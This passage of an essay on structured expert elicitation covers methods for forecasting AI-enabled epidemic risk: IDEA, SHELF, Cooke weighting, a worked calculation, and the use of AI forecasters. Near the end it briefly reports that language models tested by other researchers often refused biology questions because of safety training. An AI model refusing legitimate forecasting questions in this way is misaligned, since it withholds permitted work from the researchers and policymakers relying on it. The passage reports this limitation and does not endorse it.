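The AI researchers would estimate the chance that, by a stated date, an AI system will reach a stated score on a test of laboratory planning. The biologists would forecast the epidemic risk twice, once assuming the system reaches that score and once assuming it doesn't. Laboratory biologists know little about why people attempt attacks, so their group should include specialists in terrorism and public health. The group could also break its forecasts into stages, as Righetti did for lone attackers.

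Everyone would answer seed questions from both fields, but only the scores from a person's own field would affect that person's weight. The other scores would help in the discussion. For example, a biologist who hears an AI researcher dismiss the difficulty of laboratory work could check how well that researcher had predicted laboratory results. Hanea and Nane warn that background reading from the organiser must not contain the answers to the seed questions.

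In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, the statistician Tony O'Hagan (2019) doubts that people can judge the 5% and 95% points usually used in Cooke's method. In a classroom exercise, he asked for an upper limit on how long a drive to Heathrow airport might take. People's first answers averaged about 90 minutes whether he had asked for a limit they were 95% sure of or one they were "almost sure" of. O'Hagan prefers quartiles, which divide the possible values into four equally likely parts. But quartiles give little information about the extremes, which matter most for a catastrophe. Cooke's method can handle five points per question, so an organiser could ask for the quartiles as well as the 5% and 95% points.

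The epidemic itself either happens in the stated year or doesn't, so a range around its probability has no clear meaning. Hanea and colleagues would still ask experts for a range, because thinking about its ends may improve their best estimate. Only the best estimate would be used in calculations. Hanea and colleagues call this a sensible idea that researchers have not tested enough.

### Discussion without forced agreement

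Two established protocols could supply the middle steps. The first is IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), a two-round version of the Delphi method with more discussion. Each expert first gives a low value, a high value and a best estimate. Between the rounds, a facilitator asks the experts to explain their differences, question the evidence and look for reasons they might be wrong. The organiser combines the second-round estimates with a formula, so the experts don't have to agree. The protocol's developers have used it in conservation, intelligence analysis and biosecurity, according to *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*.

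*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested the protocol on forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many coral-eating starfish divers would count on one reef. Of 76 people randomly assigned to eight groups, 58 stayed for both rounds. Of the 44 who changed any of their best estimates, 36 became more accurate overall. The typical group's 80% ranges contained 69% of the true answers before the discussion and 77% after it. Combining all 58 people's estimates gave no better results than combining those of a group of five to nine.

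Some of the gain came from correcting slips. One participant put the starfish density at 60, then saw the other answers and changed it to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14. Someone estimating the yearly risk of an epidemic could easily make the same mistake by writing 0.3 when they mean 0.3%.

Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, used IDEA to predict whether 25 published findings in the social and behavioural sciences would replicate. On average, their 25 participants, mostly early-career psychologists, gave probabilities on the correct side of 50% for 84% of the findings. Discussion improved 254 of the 625 individual judgements, worsened 121 and left 250 unchanged.

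These gains are useful but modest, and researchers who had helped develop IDEA ran both studies. Neither study had a comparison group that reconsidered its answers without discussion, so reconsidering alone may explain part of the improvement. Wintle and colleagues also mention an earlier project in which a simple survey correctly classified 18 of 21 findings (86%). High accuracy is evidently possible without discussion, although the survey covered different findings and so doesn't show that discussion is useless.

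Participants in the reef study typically revised only three of their 13 best estimates after discussion. A discussion that changes so little is unlikely to bring two camps into agreement. It can remove disagreements that come from misreading the question, so those that remain are more likely to be real differences of opinion.

### The impartial observer

The other protocol, SHELF (the Sheffield Elicitation Framework), ends with a single probability distribution that the group accepts. O'Hagan, who developed it with Jeremy Oakley, recommends four to eight experts. They review a dossier of evidence, and each privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, then the median, then the quartiles. A facilitator then leads a discussion, and the group decides what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing all the arguments.

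Imagining an outside observer lets experts keep their own opinions while they agree on how that observer would weigh them. The earthquake committee similarly asked its panels to represent the views of a whole community. O'Hagan reports that, in his experience, experts have always reached agreement on the observer's view.

If a divided panel reaches agreement every time, that is a reason for caution. In O'Hagan's main example, five experts estimated how the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over would change by 2035. The group gave a 20% chance that the rate would rise by more than 4%, although only one of the five had privately given less than 25%. O'Hagan writes that the experts had reasons for the lower figure, but the facilitator did not record them. O'Hagan accepts that a reader will wonder whether the result is defensible.

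*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) compared SHELF with Cooke's method and equal weighting. Three specialists estimated how well a new test would detect motor neurone disease, and also answered ten seed questions. On the seed questions, SHELF scored best under two of three scoring rules, and Cooke's method scored best under the third. With three specialists and ten questions, the ranking could easily have been different. Two of the specialists had also helped to write the grant application for the trial of the test.

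SHELF also produced the narrowest ranges, which could reflect learning or overconfidence. The specialists disagreed most about how often the new test would be positive in patients whom the standard test never diagnosed. One leaned towards values below a half, one leaned towards values above a half, and one had no strong view. Weighting their answers equally gave a wide curve with more than one peak. After discussion, the group settled on a narrower curve with one peak, close to one specialist's initial view. If a panel on epidemics did the same, readers of the final curve would not know that there had been two camps.

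IDEA's private final estimates therefore suit this dispute better, but the impartial observer is still worth borrowing for an extra question. After giving a final estimate, each expert could privately say what that observer would conclude. If both camps gave similar answers, a government could use that figure even if neither camp had changed its mind. If each camp thought the observer would side with it, there would be no shared figure, and the organiser should say so.

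The two protocols also give conflicting advice about background material. SHELF's experts study the dossier before estimating anything, so that they don't rely only on the evidence they remember most easily. Hemming and colleagues suspected that the data they had supplied had pulled people's answers towards past values, and recommended holding such material back until the discussion. A compromise would be to hand out trial results and test scores at the start but hold back other people's risk estimates, because an expert who has just read that an earlier panel's median was 0.3% will find it hard to ignore.

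O'Hagan advises against inviting people with very firm opinions to a SHELF meeting, and suggests that they send their views in writing instead. In the dispute about AI and biology, following this advice would exclude the best-known members of both camps, and the result would represent only the people willing to compromise. It is safer to include these members if panelists give their final estimates privately, because no one person can then block the outcome.

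Both methods depend on the facilitator. SHELF's website suggests that an untrained facilitator who follows the documents carefully can run a competent session, but O'Hagan's article calls for an experienced one. Hanea and colleagues knew of no study that had measured how much the facilitator matters. A panel on AI and biology could have two facilitators, one from each field, so that neither group suspects them of favouring the other.

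### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a panel estimates the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2029, with and without a specific AI capability. The capability is a publicly available AI system that reaches the stated score on laboratory planning by the start of 2028. Half of the AI researchers think this is 70% likely, and the other half think it is 30% likely. Half of the biologists put the risk of an epidemic at 1.5% with the capability and 0.3% without it. The other half put it at 0.1% with the capability and 0.05% without it.

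Combining the 70% forecast with the more worried biologists' answers gives 0.7 × 1.5% + 0.3 × 0.3%, or 1.14%. The table shows all four combinations.

| | Worried biologists (1.5% with, 0.3% without) | Sceptical biologists (0.1% with, 0.05% without) |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers who say 70% | 1.14% | 0.085% |
| AI researchers who say 30% | 0.66% | 0.065% |

Replacing one group of AI researchers with the other changes the risk by a factor of 1.7 at most, while replacing one group of biologists with the other changes it by a factor of 10 to 13. O'Hagan recommends a similar check before a full elicitation, in which the organiser roughly estimates each quantity, then varies each in turn to see which affects the result most. An organiser with money for one joint test should spend it on the biologists' disagreement, because another year of argument about when AI will reach the score would barely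 narrow the range.

Weights matter more for the biologists too. With equal weights, the mean of the four combinations is 0.49%. Giving one group of AI researchers three times the weight of the other moves the mean to 0.55% or 0.43%, depending on which group gets more. Doing the same with the biologists moves it to 0.69% or 0.28%. Most of the effort to find good seed questions should therefore go into the biologists' part.

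The two camps of biologists differ by a factor of six on the risk without the capability. They also disagree on how much the capability multiplies that risk, by five in one camp and by two in the other. A laboratory trial bears mainly on the multiplier. If the capability is 50% likely, the camps' estimates of the total risk before a trial are 0.9% and 0.075%, a ratio of 12. If the trial persuaded both camps that the multiplier was three, their estimates would become 0.6% and 0.1%, a ratio of 6.

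The trial would do more to settle how much risk AI adds. Before the trial, the worried biologists estimated that the capability added 0.6 percentage points and the sceptics estimated 0.025, a ratio of 24. Afterwards, their estimates would be 0.3 and 0.05, a ratio of 6. The trial would therefore be more useful to a company deciding whether to release a model than to someone estimating the total risk. The remaining factor of six comes from disagreement about the risk without the capability, which no test of AI would settle.

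The organiser can score the trial as a crux beforehand, as in the 2023 project. If no existing system has reached the stated score, the trial would have to use weaker systems, and the camps would need to agree in advance on what to infer from the result about a stronger one.

All these calculations combine one person's probability with another person's conditional forecasts, which is valid only if the two are independent. O'Hagan defines two quantities as independent for someone if learning about one would not change their beliefs about the other, and his example is the dates of the next British general election and the next lunar eclipse. The arrival of an AI capability and its consequences are less clearly independent. The biologists' 1.5% might be an average of 2% if the capability arrives early, giving attackers time to use it, and 1% if it arrives just before the deadline. AI researchers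 who say 70% probably expect an early arrival. If they place four-fifths of that 70% in the early period, the biologists' figure should be 1.8%, and the combined risk rises from 1.14% to 1.35%.

An organiser can reduce this problem by asking about early and late arrival separately. The AI researchers could also describe the world in which they expect the capability to arrive, including what other systems and safeguards would exist, and the biologists could answer for that world. Each biologist should then see the combined results and say whether they look right.

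### One number, a range or two camps

The organiser in the example could publish 0.49% (the mean), 0.37% (the median, halfway between the middle two estimates) or 0.25% (the geometric mean). None of these is close to what either group of biologists believes. The organiser could also publish a range from 0.065% to 1.14%, or report the two groups separately. Hanea and colleagues list when not to combine estimates as a gap in the research. Williams and colleagues suggest that experts divided between two rival hypotheses may prefer to split up and produce one distribution for each hypothesis.

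In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a single probability is often the wrong way to describe AI risk. Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. From those sides, you might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But you have firm evidence for only one star in six sides, so your "Belief" in a star is 1/6. The three unseen sides could also have stars, which would make four in total, so its "Plausibility" is 4/6. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 shows how much you don't know.

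Lohn would still ask experts for a probability, but would also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Let *C* be an expert's certainty that a catastrophe will happen and *N* the certainty that it won't. The remainder, 1 − *C* − *N*, is ignorance. Belief is *C*, Plausibility is 1 − *N*, and Lohn calculates the probability as *C*/(*C* + *N*).

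Two people can then agree about the evidence for a catastrophe and still give very different probabilities. Lohn's example uses figures close to those of the two groups in the 2023 project on AI risk. A sceptic with *C* = 0.05% and *N* = 49.95% gets a probability of 0.1%. A concerned person with the same *C* but *N* = 0.15% gets 25%. They disagree only about how much evidence there is against a catastrophe. If biologists were divided in this way, it would be most useful to look for barriers that stop epidemics from starting, and more demonstrations of what AI can do would change few minds. Lohn acknowledges that the real groups in 2023 probably disagreed about both kinds of evidence.

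The approach still leaves the problem of choosing a pooling rule. In another of Lohn's examples, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If both assign the remainder to ignorance, their combined Belief in a catastrophe is 32%. If both assign it to no catastrophe, the combined Belief is 3% under one standard rule and 4.2% under another. These rules also treat the experts as independent sources of evidence, which they aren't if they have read the same papers. Lohn suggests a form of geometric averaging for such cases and calls the variety of rules an important shortcoming.

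Belief and Plausibility are also harder to test than probabilities. An organiser can check probabilities against seed questions, but if someone gives a Belief of 5% and a Plausibility of 60%, almost any frequency between the two might seem to fit. Lohn concedes that such answers may be less accurate than probabilities, because people have had less practice with them, and says that the aim is to understand and communicate risk better. The panel should therefore use the two extra questions in its discussion, to draw out reasons, and still give its final estimates as probabilities.

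The main objection to reporting ranges and separate camps is that decision-makers need a single figure. Hanea and colleagues accept that several estimates may sometimes be more useful, particularly when rival schools of thought are far apart, but write that decision-makers most often need one combined estimate. A regulator must either restrict a model or allow it, and one given only a range will choose a point in it, perhaps without saying so.

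However, the regulator doesn't always need a single figure. If it restricts any model whose risk exceeds 0.05%, all four combinations in the example lead to a restriction. If the limit is 2%, none does. Pooling matters only when the limit falls between the estimates. With a limit of 0.5%, only the worried biologists' figures lead to a restriction, whichever AI researchers are right. A regulator using the mean, 0.49%, would narrowly allow the model. But if the AI researchers' average forecast rose from 50% to 53%, the mean would pass 0.5% and the regulator would restrict the model, although neither group of biologists would regard that shift as decisive.

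When the limit falls between the two camps' estimates, the regulator has to choose which camp's errors to risk. Acting on the highest estimate protects against the worst case but lets the most worried camp decide. Waiting until every estimate exceeds the limit lets the sceptics decide. The mean, which preserves expected harm, is a reasonable compromise if both camps seem equally likely to be right. This is a policy choice, and the panel should not make it for the regulator by publishing only one figure.

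The organiser could publish the mean, median and geometric mean every time, and also report two camps if the final estimates are clearly split. The organiser should define "clearly" before seeing any answers. One definition might require a gap of at least a factor of five, with at least a quarter of the panel on each side. Those numbers are arbitrary, but fixing them early stops anyone from finding or hiding a split to suit a conclusion.

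### Secrets, expiry dates and AI forecasters

Some of the best evidence is secret or dangerous to share. The organiser could form a small subgroup of members from both camps who have permission to see it. They would give estimates before and after seeing the evidence, and the organiser would publish only the numbers. If the subgroup's median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.6%, readers would learn that the evidence had doubled it without learning what the evidence was.

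This falls short of Cooke's condition that outsiders be able to scrutinise an estimate, because nobody outside the subgroup could tell whether the secret evidence justified the change. Including both camps gives some protection, since a sceptic who raises an estimate after seeing a company's data is more convincing than a worried expert who does the same. SHELF's records would suit this arrangement because they list the participants and summarise the arguments without showing who made each one.

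The estimates would also go out of date much faster than those for earthquakes. Each published figure should have an expiry date, perhaps six months away, and a list of events that would make it expire sooner. These might include a new model scoring above a stated threshold, the release of a comparable open-weight model, or the result of a new laboratory trial.

Dividing the questions makes the estimate easier to update. When an AI system reaches the stated score, the capability forecast is no longer needed, and the organiser can go directly to the biologists for new answers. As with the 1.5% in the 2025 survey, their earlier conditional answers should not automatically become the new estimate. The reef study took five weeks by conference call, email and electronic forms, so asking the same biologists twice a year would be feasible.

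AI systems have become good forecasters, and they could update their forecasts far more often than human panelists. AFP (2026) reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AI systems took the top two places in that September's Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found a statistical tie between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasters. An AI system can also answer hundreds of seed questions, so its accuracy score would be more reliable than any human panelist's.

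These results come from questions that resolved within months, so they are weaker evidence about rare catastrophes. They do not justify giving AI systems ordinary seats on the panel. Ten copies of one model are closer to one opinion than to ten, and adding them to a panel of ten people would give that opinion half the weight. Models from different companies may also share much of their training text, including earlier surveys, and could repeat a published figure such as 0.3% as if it were an independent estimate. Seed questions would have to concern events after a model's training ended, since its training data might otherwise include the answers.

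A company's model would also be estimating the danger of that company's products, and its safety training might make it refuse questions about biology, as the models that Lee and colleagues tested often did. In a study of cyberattacks, language models that stood in for experts expressed less uncertainty than the human experts. For now, the organiser could use models from several companies, report their estimates separately from the human ones, and leave them out of the pooled figures. The organiser could still check the AI forecasts between meetings and call the panel back early if, for example, several models that had done well on the seed questions all doubled their estimates in the same week.
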